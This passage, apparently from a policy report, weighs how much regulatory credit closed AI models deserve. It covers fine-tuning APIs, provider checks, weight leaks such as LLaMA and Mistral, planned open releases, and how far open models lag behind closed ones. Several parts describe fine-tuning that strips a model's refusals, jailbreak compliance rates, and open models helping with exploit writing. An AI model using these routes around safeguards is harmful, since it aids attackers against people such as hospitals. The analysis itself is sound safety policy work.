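Suppose a hospital wants a hosted model to sort patients' letters the way its clerks do. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes how to do this through a fine-tuning API. The hospital uploads a file of sample letters with the correct answers and chooses an OpenAI model as a base. OpenAI then trains a variant on its own machines, which may take minutes or hours. Google Cloud, which sells a similar service for its Gemini models, explains that the training adjusts the weights to bring the model's predictions closer to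 the customer's answers. The hospital receives a name for its private variant to use in its requests, not a copy of the model, and OpenAI runs the variant.

A fine-tuning API loosens the control over modification that Shevlane wanted, although the provider still keeps the weights. Stanford HAI found that fine-tuning through a provider's public API can weaken a model's built-in refusals, even when the customer doesn't intend it. Fine-tuning leaves in place the provider's identity checks, filters, logs and ability to revoke access.

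A provider loses more protection from fine-tuning access if it relies mainly on refusals rather than on these outer safeguards. Fable 5's protection against hacking requests relies heavily on classifiers, which would keep running if Anthropic let customers tune the model. The outer safeguards also have to cover the tuned variants. A provider that tested its filters only on the original model's answers doesn't know how well they work on a variant's.

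### Which models customers can tune in late 2026

Providers mostly keep their strongest models out of their public fine-tuning services. The only Anthropic model listed as tunable in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* is Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024. When AWS opened Claude 3 Haiku tuning to all Bedrock customers, it described the service in *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) as the only fully managed way to tune a Claude model. Bedrock also offers tuning for several of Meta's Llama models, but any screening by AWS adds little there, because a customer AWS refuses can download Llama and tune it elsewhere.

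OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning platform in stages, according to its *Deprecations*. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never used the platform. On 2 July it shut out those that had not run a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers won't be able to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. The choice of models was already narrow. A customer wrote in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that only variants of GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o4-mini were available. OpenAI scheduled the tuned versions of o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest of the GPT-4.1 models, for shutdown on 23 October.

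Google has offered more fine-tuning access. StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026) reported in June that Google's documentation listed Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the older 2.5 Pro and Flash models as available for tuning. According to a forum post, *Supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints*, Gemini 2.5 Pro was due to shut down on 17 October. The poster, who runs a commercial service on a tuned copy, asked whether Google would allow tuning of any later Pro model. If it has not, Google's customers can now tune only models from the Flash line.

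Customers may be able to tune a model through a reseller when its developer's own platform doesn't allow it. Microsoft (2026) announced in May that reinforcement fine-tuning of OpenAI's GPT-5, which trains the model by grading its answers, had reached "gated" general availability on its Foundry platform. "Gated" implies that Microsoft decides which customers get access. A regulator that asks only OpenAI who can tune its models could therefore miss some of those customers. GPT-5 is no longer at the frontier, and OpenAI plans to remove the August 2025 version from its own API on 11 December.

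### What providers check

Microsoft has described automatic checks before and after training. Software scans the customer's data, and the job fails if the scan finds harmful content above a set severity. Before the customer can deploy the trained variant, Microsoft tests whether it gives harmful answers.

The data check can reject acceptable data and pass data that makes the model less safe. Microsoft's sample error message names hate, self-harm and violence as the reasons for a rejection, so the check might well reject a hospital's upload of letters from psychiatric patients. Harmless data that happens to weaken the model's refusals would pass, which makes the test after training the more important of the two. Before granting lighter regulation, a regulator would need to know whether that test covers hacking and biological weapons as well as offensive content.

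A provider can also intervene during training, because the job runs on its machines. OpenAI saves a full copy of the model after each pass through the customer's data and lets the customer deploy any of the last three. Testing only the final copy would leave the others unchecked.

OpenAI also tells customers to evaluate their tuned models to make sure they suit the intended use. This is sensible advice for a hospital, which would want to know if its letter-sorting model had started giving dangerous medical advice. It doesn't protect against a gang that tunes a model for attacks, because the gang wants the model to be dangerous.

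No provider could give every private variant the weeks of expert testing that a new frontier model gets. A provider can instead work out once, before opening the service, how dangerous a customer could make the model, then run quick automatic tests on each variant.

### OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss

OpenAI made a similar assessment before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of open-weight models had usually estimated possible harm by how often the released version refused unsafe requests, but determined attackers can change that version. The OpenAI team therefore fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for biology and cybersecurity to try to estimate the worst that anyone could do with it in those fields.

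The team compared the result with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below "High" under its safety rules, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 overall. It may have added slightly to what open models could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field. The findings contributed to the decision to publish.

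This was a much better test than counting refusals, though OpenAI was judging its own product. The comparison with other open models probably overstated what gpt-oss added because, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, they did not tune those models in the same way. The conclusion applies only to gpt-oss and the models available in August 2025, so it offers no reassurance about a stronger model.

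### Should a closed model face the same test?

The reason for the gpt-oss assessment applies to any closed model that the public can fine-tune, because customers can use versions other than the one the developer tested. But customers of a fine-tuning API have less freedom than people who have downloaded the weights. They can use only the training methods on offer, the provider can reject their data or the finished variant, and the variant runs behind the provider's filters. Assuming that an attacker can retrain the model without limits would overstate the risk of the service.

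A fairer assessment would measure how dangerous a customer could make the model by fine-tuning it through the service, first without the outer safeguards and then with them. Some of that work is already routine. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tested their leading models without some or all of the trained refusals, which shows what a customer would get if tuning removed the refusals and changed nothing else. Those tests don't show how much skill extra training could add, and many honest customers pay for tuning because it adds skill.

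Skill gained through fine-tuning affects a model's designation most when the model is just below a threshold. For example, a law might put a model in a strict class if it writes working exploits in more than half of a set of trials. A model that succeeds in 45% of trials with its refusals off would fall outside that class. If a customer could raise the rate to 55% by fine-tuning, a regulator that tested only the original model would have classified it wrongly. Fine-tuning could not change the class of a model such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI already places at its Critical level for hacking. Assessing Astra would instead help regulators decide which duties should come with any fine-tuning service.

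The main objection is that requiring the assessment for every tunable model would be too costly for small companies whose models are nowhere near dangerous. Some would stop offering tuning, which would hurt customers like the hospital. A regulator could limit the requirement to models in or near the strict class. A provider that allows no tuning would not need the assessment for a closed release, though it would become relevant if the provider later decided to publish the weights.

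### When a customer becomes a provider in the EU

In the EU, a customer who modifies a model normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The European Commission treats passing that threshold as a sign that the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk has changed significantly.

For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the customer would have to use more than 2 × 10^25, twice the amount that puts a new model in the EU's strictest class. Customers of closed models often can't know the original figure, and if they can't estimate it either, the threshold for a model in the strictest class falls to a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Even that would take about 17,500 Nvidia A100 processors a week at their rated speed, far more computation than a tuning job that finishes within hours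 is likely to use.

A customer who crosses the threshold with a model from the strictest class takes on that class's duties for the modified version and must notify the Commission. The customer's documentation, copyright policy and training summary only need to cover the modification. The threshold is relative because modifying a large model takes more compute than making the same change to a small one, and the Commission did not want to discourage people from modifying small models.

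The European Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet the one-third compute threshold, which it describes as forward-looking. In its FAQ, it presents the high threshold as a way to let most companies build on existing models without excessive regulation. That is reasonable in some cases, since a hospital that adapts a model to sort letters should not have to write a systemic-risk assessment. However, compute measures how much training a customer did, not what the training changed. A customer who weakens a model's refusals could use the same amount as one who teaches it the hospital's filing system, and both would stay far below the threshold.

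This leaves a gap for small modifications that make a model more dangerous. The customer has no duties as a provider, so any duty must fall on the original provider. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications would change the systemic risk. By implication, the provider should be able to foresee the effects of smaller ones and include them in its risk assessment. But the guidelines include no instruction to test each customer's variant.

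The gap is easier to close for hosted models than for downloaded ones. In a fine-tuning API, the provider runs the training for the customer. The guidelines don't make clear which of them counts as making the modification, though the provider's control of the weights suggests that it is the provider. The Commission could resolve this by stating that a company that trains and hosts its customers' variants must include them in its risk assessment. For downloaded weights, the original developer has no list of the variants and no way to test them.

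The one-third figure is also only indicative. The underlying test considers whether a modification significantly changes systemic risk, so the Commission could treat a small modification as significant if it had evidence of such a change. It would probably need to get that evidence from the hosting company.

### How much credit survives

The invented example of 1,000 would-be misusers, of whom 400 passed the identity checks and 40 got help, gives a rough idea of what is at stake. Suppose refusals stop half of the 400, and filters and bans then stop 80% of the rest, which again leaves 40. Suppose also that tuning removes the refusals completely, that every misuser who can tune the model does so, and that under vetted fine-tuning the provider mistakenly approves 20 of the 400.

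| Fine-tuning design | Misusers served if filters and bans work as assumed | If they are half as good | If they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 120 | 200 |
| Vetted customers only | 42 | 126 | 210 |
| Open to every customer | 80 | 240 | 400 |

A developer that offers no fine-tuning keeps whatever credit it has earned through its other controls. One that offers vetted fine-tuning loses little of that credit in this example, but the 20 misusers who get approval are likely to be the most patient and best-funded of the 400, so the added harm could be greater than an estimate based on the numbers alone. A regulator could reasonably leave most of the credit in place if the provider names its fine-tuning customers, keeps its filters running on their variants, and tests each variant for the dangers that put the model in its class.

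Open fine-tuning doubles the number of misusers served to 80. That is still far below the 1,000 that open weights would serve, so treating the two alike would be a mistake. The developer should lose all credit for trained refusals and keep credit only for outer safeguards tested on tuned variants. It should also have to complete the worst-case assessment before opening the service. If the filters fail, no refusals remain to stop anyone who got past the identity checks.

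A developer that ends fine-tuning doesn't immediately return to the first row of the table. OpenAI, for example, will keep running its customers' existing fine-tuned variants after 6 January 2027, until it retires the underlying models. A regulator would need to know how many variants remain in use and which safety tests they passed before treating such a platform as closed to tuning.

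## Leaks and later releases of closed models

If a closed model's weights become public, its provider can lose the benefit of all its controls at once, including customer checks and the decision not to offer fine-tuning. Regulators should therefore base any lighter treatment of a closed model partly on how long it is likely to stay closed.

### How a restricted model becomes public

Some closed models leak when a person or company that received the weights passes them on. Others become public because the developer decides to publish them. A gang that wants the model gains about the same either way. But a developer that plans to publish can test the model beforehand, while a leak takes the developer by surprise.

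Developers also release separate open models while keeping others closed, and this can be mistaken for opening a closed model. OpenAI published gpt-oss in 2025 but keeps its best systems behind an API, according to NDTV's *The Great AI Rift*. Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed flagship in April 2026 and released Muse Glimmer, a much smaller open-weight model, on 10 August. A user banned from Spark could download Glimmer that day but still couldn't run Spark. Distillation through fake accounts doesn't open a closed model either, because it copies some of the model's ability but none of its weights.

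### Two leaks

According to CyberScoop, Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers in February 2023, approving them case by case. Other large companies let outsiders use their models only through a website or an API, but Meta let approved researchers download the weights. *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* (Computing) reported that on 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests, somebody posted a link to the files on 4chan. Instructions for downloading them soon appeared on GitHub, and some 4chan users claimed to be running the model on their own machines.

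In June 2023, Senator Hawley and another US senator wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking how the company had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA and what it had done to prevent abuse (Hawley, 2023). They also asked how Meta was changing its policies in response to the model's "unrestrained availability". Meta could change how it released later models, but it could not change who already had LLaMA. Its approval process vetted researchers before they got the files and gave Meta no control over the files afterwards.

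A model from the French developer Mistral leaked on 4chan in January 2024. In VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. Mistral had built the model quickly from Meta's Llama 2 to start working with a few selected customers. Mensch said that the main training finished on the day Mistral released its open model Mistral 7B, which Contrary Research dates to September 2023. The customer therefore had the finished model for at most about four months before the leak.

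The leaked copy was compressed and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer work out whose copy leaked but doesn't stop anyone from running the model. Mensch called the model old, but The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that it matched or beat Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had published, in most early tests by users.

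### Models that developers chose to open

Elon Musk's company xAI launched its chatbot Grok in November 2023. On 11 March 2024 Musk said that xAI would open-source it, and six days later the company released the weights of Grok-1. The Verge Today's *xAI open sources Grok* describes the release as a base model that xAI had not yet tuned for conversation. xAI therefore published an earlier stage of the model than its customers had been using.

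xAI published Grok 2.5 in August 2025. Musk called it the company's "best model last year", according to Jiang, in *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, so almost eight months at least had passed since it was xAI's leading model. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* notes that the licence limited commercial products derived from the model. That may matter to a company with lawyers, but it would not deter a gang.

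At the same time, Musk promised to open Grok 3, which xAI had launched in February 2025, in about six months. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reported that when the six months were up, a user on X asked whether Grok 3 would be openly available, and Musk answered "Yes". xAI apparently had still not published it by the summer of 2026, but the evidence is weak, since it comes from 0dev's *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, which summarises a Reddit discussion.

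Two more closed models became public in 2026. Z.ai opened GLM-5.3 in August, two weeks after announcing it. Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). According to the news site Arab48, the open model is based on Muse Spark 1.2, a later version than the one Meta launched in April, and Meta's stronger Muse Wonder models remain available only as a service.

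Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because of the risks of open weights, and reported that the model met the release thresholds in Meta's own safety framework. The company published detailed results with the weights but said that the full evaluation report would come later. Outsiders could therefore read the full report only when it was too late to influence the decision to release the weights.

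| Model | Who had it first | How it became public | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Approved researchers, who downloaded it | Leak, March 2023 | About a week |
| Mistral's early model | Selected customers | Leak by a customer's employee, January 2024 | At most about four months |
| Grok-1 | Users of xAI's chatbot | Developer's choice, March 2024 | About four months |
| Grok 2.5 | Users of xAI's service | Developer's choice, August 2025 | Almost eight months or more |
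| GLM-5.3 | Security partners, then customers | Developer's choice, August 2026 | Two weeks |
| Muse Spark | Users of Meta's services | Developer's choice, October 2026, with extra safety training | About six months after the first version |
| Grok 3 | Users of xAI's service | Promised for about February 2026, but apparently not published by that summer | More than a year |

In both leaks, the developer had sent the weights to someone else, while in the four completed releases, the developers kept the weights until they chose to publish them. This fits the idea that a model is safer from leaks on its developer's servers than on a customer's, but six cases are too few to estimate a leak rate. They also include only models that became public. Nobody has counted the models that developers sent to partners without a leak, and a spy who stole weights would have good reason not to reveal the theft.

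The cases are also weak evidence of how well today's leading developers protect their weights. Both leaks happened before 2025, and neither Meta nor Mistral was guarding a model that it considered dangerous. The incentives to protect weights and to steal them are both stronger now.

Offering a model as a service can also involve sending its weights to another company. AWS keeps its own copies of the models it resells, so the secrecy of a "closed" model on Bedrock depends on the security of both AWS and the developer. A regulator that wants to know whether a model is hosted only should ask for a list of every organisation that holds the weights.

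### Why a small chance of a leak matters so much

In the invented example of 1,000 would-be misusers, closed access let 40 get help and open weights let all 1,000 get it. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the weights become public at the start of the year. The expected number of misusers who get help during the year is then:

0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 88

A one-in-twenty chance that the weights leak raises the expected number of misusers from 40 to 88, and 50 of those 88 come from the leak case. Even perfect account checks and filters would leave those 50, whereas perfect protection of the weights would bring the expected number back to 40. Each extra percentage point of leak risk adds about 10 misusers, so a developer that can't show whether its risk is 1% or 10% can't show whether to expect about 50 misusers or 136.

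The 5% is an assumption, and the leaks of LLaMA and the Mistral model can't confirm it. A regulator would have to estimate the figure from the developer's security, which is hard for outsiders to inspect.

Unlike other failures, a leak can't be repaired by the developer. Suppose somebody finds a universal jailbreak that defeats every safeguard except the identity checks, and the developer fixes it after a month. If misuse is spread evenly over the year, the number of misusers who get help rises from 40 to 70. If the weights leak instead, the number is 1,000, and the developer can't reduce it the following year.

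Suppose that 1,000 new people want the model's help with misuse each year, and that the weights have a 5% chance of leaking each year. If the developer could recall leaked weights every December, the expected number of people who get that help over five years would be 440. Because the developer can't recall them, the chance that the weights are public reaches about 23% in the fifth year, and the expected number is about 874. The real difference is probably smaller, because published models may catch up within five years, and misusers could then use those instead.

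Anthropic's Dario Amodei makes the same argument about open models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, reply that scrutiny of open models could entrench the companies asking for it. Anthropic stands to gain from stricter rules for open models, but the argument also applies to its own models, because it implies that a leak of their weights would be far worse than a failure of their filters.

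When a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the planned date matters much more than the possibility of a leak. If it publishes on 1 July and misuse is again spread evenly, the expected number for the year is 520 even without a leak. In the known cases, developers chose to open models twice as often as recipients leaked them, so a regulator should ask about release plans as carefully as about security.

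### Planned opening as policy

In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, published *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer. The paper proposes a safe harbour from antitrust law for companies that commit to publishing capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule. Each version would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. American developers want the safe harbour because it would legally protect them when they cooperate on security threats.

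The memo bases its argument mainly on Chinese dominance of open-weight AI. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models. Any company with servers can offer a published model, so prices fall towards the cost of computing. American developers publish open models irregularly, and other companies can't plan products around releases that may never come. Musk's promise to open Grok 3 is a good example of this problem.

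Gupta, Fuller and Speer also argue that Chinese models are less secure. They cite a 2025 US government evaluation in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American reference models. AI agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked. This is a strong argument for a hospital choosing a model to build on, because hijacked software could expose patients' records, but a weak argument about misuse, because a gang that wants help with an attack can also strip the refusals from an American open model. Hedlin (2026) acknowledges this in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, while making a similar case for American open models.

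The proposal also helps regulators. If everybody knows when a developer will publish, a regulator can schedule the stricter tests beforehand and end any credit for closed release on that date. Z.ai's two weeks and xAI's six days left little time to do either.

Some objections concern the safe harbour itself. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. Lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies have questioned whether an exemption would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. The Manhattan Institute responds that regular open releases would increase competition below the frontier. These releases would help companies that build on open models, but would do less for a rival trying to sell one.

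Antitrust officials doubt that developers need an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who used to lead the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that existing law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. If they are right, an exemption would mostly give developers what they already have, and few would publish valuable models in return.

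*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) defends a bill meant to ensure that antitrust law doesn't deter legitimate cooperation on AI security. Mondaq gives some support to the view that the law is unclear, noting that the government's 2014 policy on sharing information about cyber threats doesn't necessarily settle whether competitors may coordinate on the pace of development or the timing of releases. The bill's safe harbour is therefore probably more useful to developers that want to slow down together than to those that only want to exchange warnings about attacks.

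The most serious safety objection is that a release schedule can conflict with a risk evaluation, which protects people only if it can stop a release. Companies can't plan around the schedule unless the releases usually happen. An evaluator who failed a model would break the promise the safe harbour was meant to secure, so the company and the government would both have a reason to want the model to pass. If the evaluator passes a dangerous model by mistake, nobody can withdraw it after release.

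According to SmarterX, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has proposed widening access to models in stages, from a monitored API to published weights, and moving to the next stage only when the evidence supports it. *Beyond the Binary* also favours sharing more capable models under the right conditions and restricting them when there are credible threats of misuse. Such plans are safer than fixed release dates, but they don't give start-ups a date to plan for. The Manhattan Institute memo asks for both dates and evaluations, and admits that few models will be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, be safe enough to publish, and pose no threat to their developers' intellectual property.

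### When the release mode changes

If a regulator puts a model in a lighter class because the model is closed, it has to move the model into the stricter class before the developer publishes the weights, so it needs to learn of the planned release in time.

Public announcements are a poor trigger for moving a model into the stricter class. Meta published Muse Spark's weights 66 days after promising to, while xAI gave six days' notice of Grok-1's release. Grok 3 would have entered the stricter class in August 2025 because of a promise that xAI apparently still hadn't kept a year later. A better trigger is a formal notice that the developer must send a fixed time before publication. The EU's guidelines may not always require such a notice.

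A leak comes without notice. The regulator can reclassify the model the next day, but by then the only useful duties are to report the leak, warn likely victims and describe what the model can do. The test for an open release therefore has to come earlier, ideally before the developer sends the weights to any outside organisation. Under that rule, Meta would have had to assess LLaMA as an open model before approving its first researcher. In both known leaks, somebody outside the company had received the files, which supports applying the rule even to a developer with a few careful partners, though it may seem harsh.

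Releasing a separate open model should not change a closed model's regulatory class. Muse Glimmer did not let the public run Muse Spark, so Spark could have kept its credit for account checks after 10 August. Muse Spark Open is different because Meta built it from a version of the closed model. Once people could download it, Meta's account checks on Spark 1.2 no longer restricted access to much, even if the open version differs in its safety training. The account checks on Muse Wonder still counted toward lighter regulation.

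The model's move out of the lighter class should also be permanent. If a developer deletes the model's weights from Hugging Face and goes back to offering it only as a service, the downloaded copies remain in use. Returning the model to the lighter class would reward the developer for controls that anyone with a copy can avoid.

A simpler approach is to designate models regardless of how they are released, so that a change of plan affects only the duties. Tech Policy Press' *US government's AI risk review should apply to open weight models* argues that companies should have to reduce a model's risks to acceptable levels whether or not they later decide to publish it. Under such a rule, Meta's model would have been in the same class in April and in October. The regulator would have needed to decide only which tests Meta had to finish before 15 October, and would have kept oversight of the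 model even if a notice had been missed.

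## How quickly open models catch up

A developer's access controls can protect less and less over time, even if its weights stay secret for years. If another company publishes an open-weight model that is equally good at hacking, a gang that attacks hospitals can download that one instead. The time open models take to catch up therefore limits how much risk closed release can remove.

### How researchers measure the lag

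Capability lag is the time between a capability appearing in a closed model and appearing in an open-weight one. To measure it, researchers choose a test score and calculate the time between the first closed model reaching it and the first open model reaching it. If a closed model first solves half of a set of hacking tasks on 1 February and an open one does so on 1 June, the lag at that score is four months.

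Researchers often start from an open model and look back to when a closed model first performed as well. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted back from the day each major model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten its score. He used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a combined score meant for comparing models over time. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 64 days earlier. K3.1 Pro was still the best open model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

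Measuring an open model's lag from the first closed model to reach its score can understate how long a particular closed model stays ahead. Suppose the best closed model scores 50 in January, a new one scores 60 in June, and an open model scores 51 in August. The June model was the first closed one to pass 51, so this method gives a lag of two months, although no open model has matched the June model yet. Similarly, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated that GLM-5.2, with 51 points on another Artificial Analysis index, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. A regulator considering credit for Fable 5's controls needs to know when an open model will reach 60, which nobody can measure in advance.

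### Why the answer depends on the test

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 shortly after its release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model scored 91.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 92.9% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On PortBench, which involves rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. The lag looks negligible on GPQA because every strong model now scores above 90% on it. PortBench is also private, so developers can't train their models on it.

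Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that it is a mistake to judge all models by one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is useful only for models from a particular era. Old tests stop separating strong models, and new ones give all the older models scores near zero.

Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, shows how misleading one index can be. Open models' lag behind closed models on the main Artificial Analysis index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin doubted this prediction and repeated the calculation for 18 benchmarks, where the average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On the predicted date, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index.

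Results on single tests vary even more. The open model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, so open models did not lag on that test. Open models trail by about seven months on a test of judging furniture assembly from photographs, according to *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

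### The main estimates

Epoch's broader estimate, by Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson, uses an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open model and looked for the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated the index many times from resampled results. They counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of paired comparisons.

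On that basis Epoch AI found an average lag of four months. The 5% rule is lenient toward open models, and the lag rises to six months if the open model's main estimate must exceed the closed model's. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated three months for the period since January 2023. Edwards and Emberson think their figure may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading laboratories don't always release their best models.

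*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for novices to problems for people with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched a closed model released five months before it.

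AISI also ran both models through simulated attacks on whole networks. One has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, links this larger gap to the idea that open models can look strong on narrow tests but generalise less well. Anthropic sells closed models. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

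Overall, AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It warned that these results can't be used to draw conclusions about other capabilities or to predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

| Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
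| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| UK AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 by 3 December |

There is now some evidence on how quickly open models are catching up with the April jumps. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the model's hacking ability as significantly below that of the newest frontier models. A month later, Z.ai published GLM-5.3 and reported a score of 54.4 on ExploitBench, compared with the 57.2 CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. If those scores are comparable, within five months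 of Mythos Preview's announcement an open model nearly matched it on that test, sooner than the six to twelve months Anthropic had expected. The real difference may be somewhat larger, since CAISI's score for GLM-5.2 was three points lower than Z.ai's own. ExploitBench also covers flaws in only one component of the Chrome browser, so a good score doesn't show that a model can carry out a long attack.

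The lag may now be growing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware, late November) reports that Chinese developers are losing access to rented American chips and projects a lag of up to nine months. It also cites an Epoch estimate that puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Chinese policy could also lengthen the lag, because Chinese companies publish the strongest open models. On 3 December the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by Raschka's measure. If China's draft export rules stopped Moonshot and Z.ai from publishing their best weights, the lag would be closer to six months than three.

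### What a four-month lag does to the example

In the invented example of 1,000 would-be misusers a year, 40 get help from a closed model and all 1,000 get it from open weights. Now suppose that an equally good open model arrives after four months, and that every misuser then switches to it. If misuse is spread evenly over the year, the number who succeed is:

40 × 4/12 + 1,000 × 8/12 = 680

Closed release therefore cuts successful misuse by 32% over the year, not by 96%. Each extra month of lag prevents another 80 successes.

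| Lag | Successes in the year | Cut compared with open weights |
|---|---|---|
| 64 days | 832 | 17% |
| 4 months | 680 | 32% |
| 6 months | 520 | 48% |
| 7 months | 440 | 56% |
| 9 months | 280 | 72% |
| No open model within the year | 40 | 96% |

The calculation assumes that people whom the closed provider turns away give up. In the first four months, the controls stop 320 people. If all of them come back when the open model appears, the total for the year is 1,000, and closed release has only delayed the harm. If half come back, the total is 840, a 16% reduction. Well-funded gangs are the most likely to wait.

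The open model may also be a poor substitute. If it gives only 60% of misusers the help they want, and the rest keep trying the closed service with the same low success rate as before, the total falls to about 424, a cut of 58%. AISI's network test suggests that this could happen in long attacks, since GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

But misusers compare the models they can get, and open models refuse few harmful requests. GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's ten exploit-writing tasks, and The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 helped with attacks "without pushback". The public version of GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, completed only 2.4% of OpenAI's exploit tasks. A gang without access to a less restricted tier may therefore prefer an open model long before it matches the closed model's full ability. For that gang the lag is shorter than any of the estimates above, and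 some of the 1,000 may have an adequate open model on the day the closed one comes out.

### Who can run the largest open models

The example also assumes that all the misusers can run the open model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, the precision CAISI used for GLM-5.2, they take up 2.8 terabytes. A Rubin processor, Nvidia's newest, holds 288 gigabytes, so it takes ten just to store the model. Few amateurs have that much hardware at home. Models that people can often run on their own machines are much weaker. Tom's Hardware reports a score of 20 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B, compared with 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2.

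Misusers don't need to own the hardware, though. Many companies run open models for paying customers. One of them, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. These hosts can check identities and close accounts, much as OpenAI can, but a banned customer can move to another host. A gang with technical skill can also rent processors and run a private copy, as CAISI did to test GLM-5.2.

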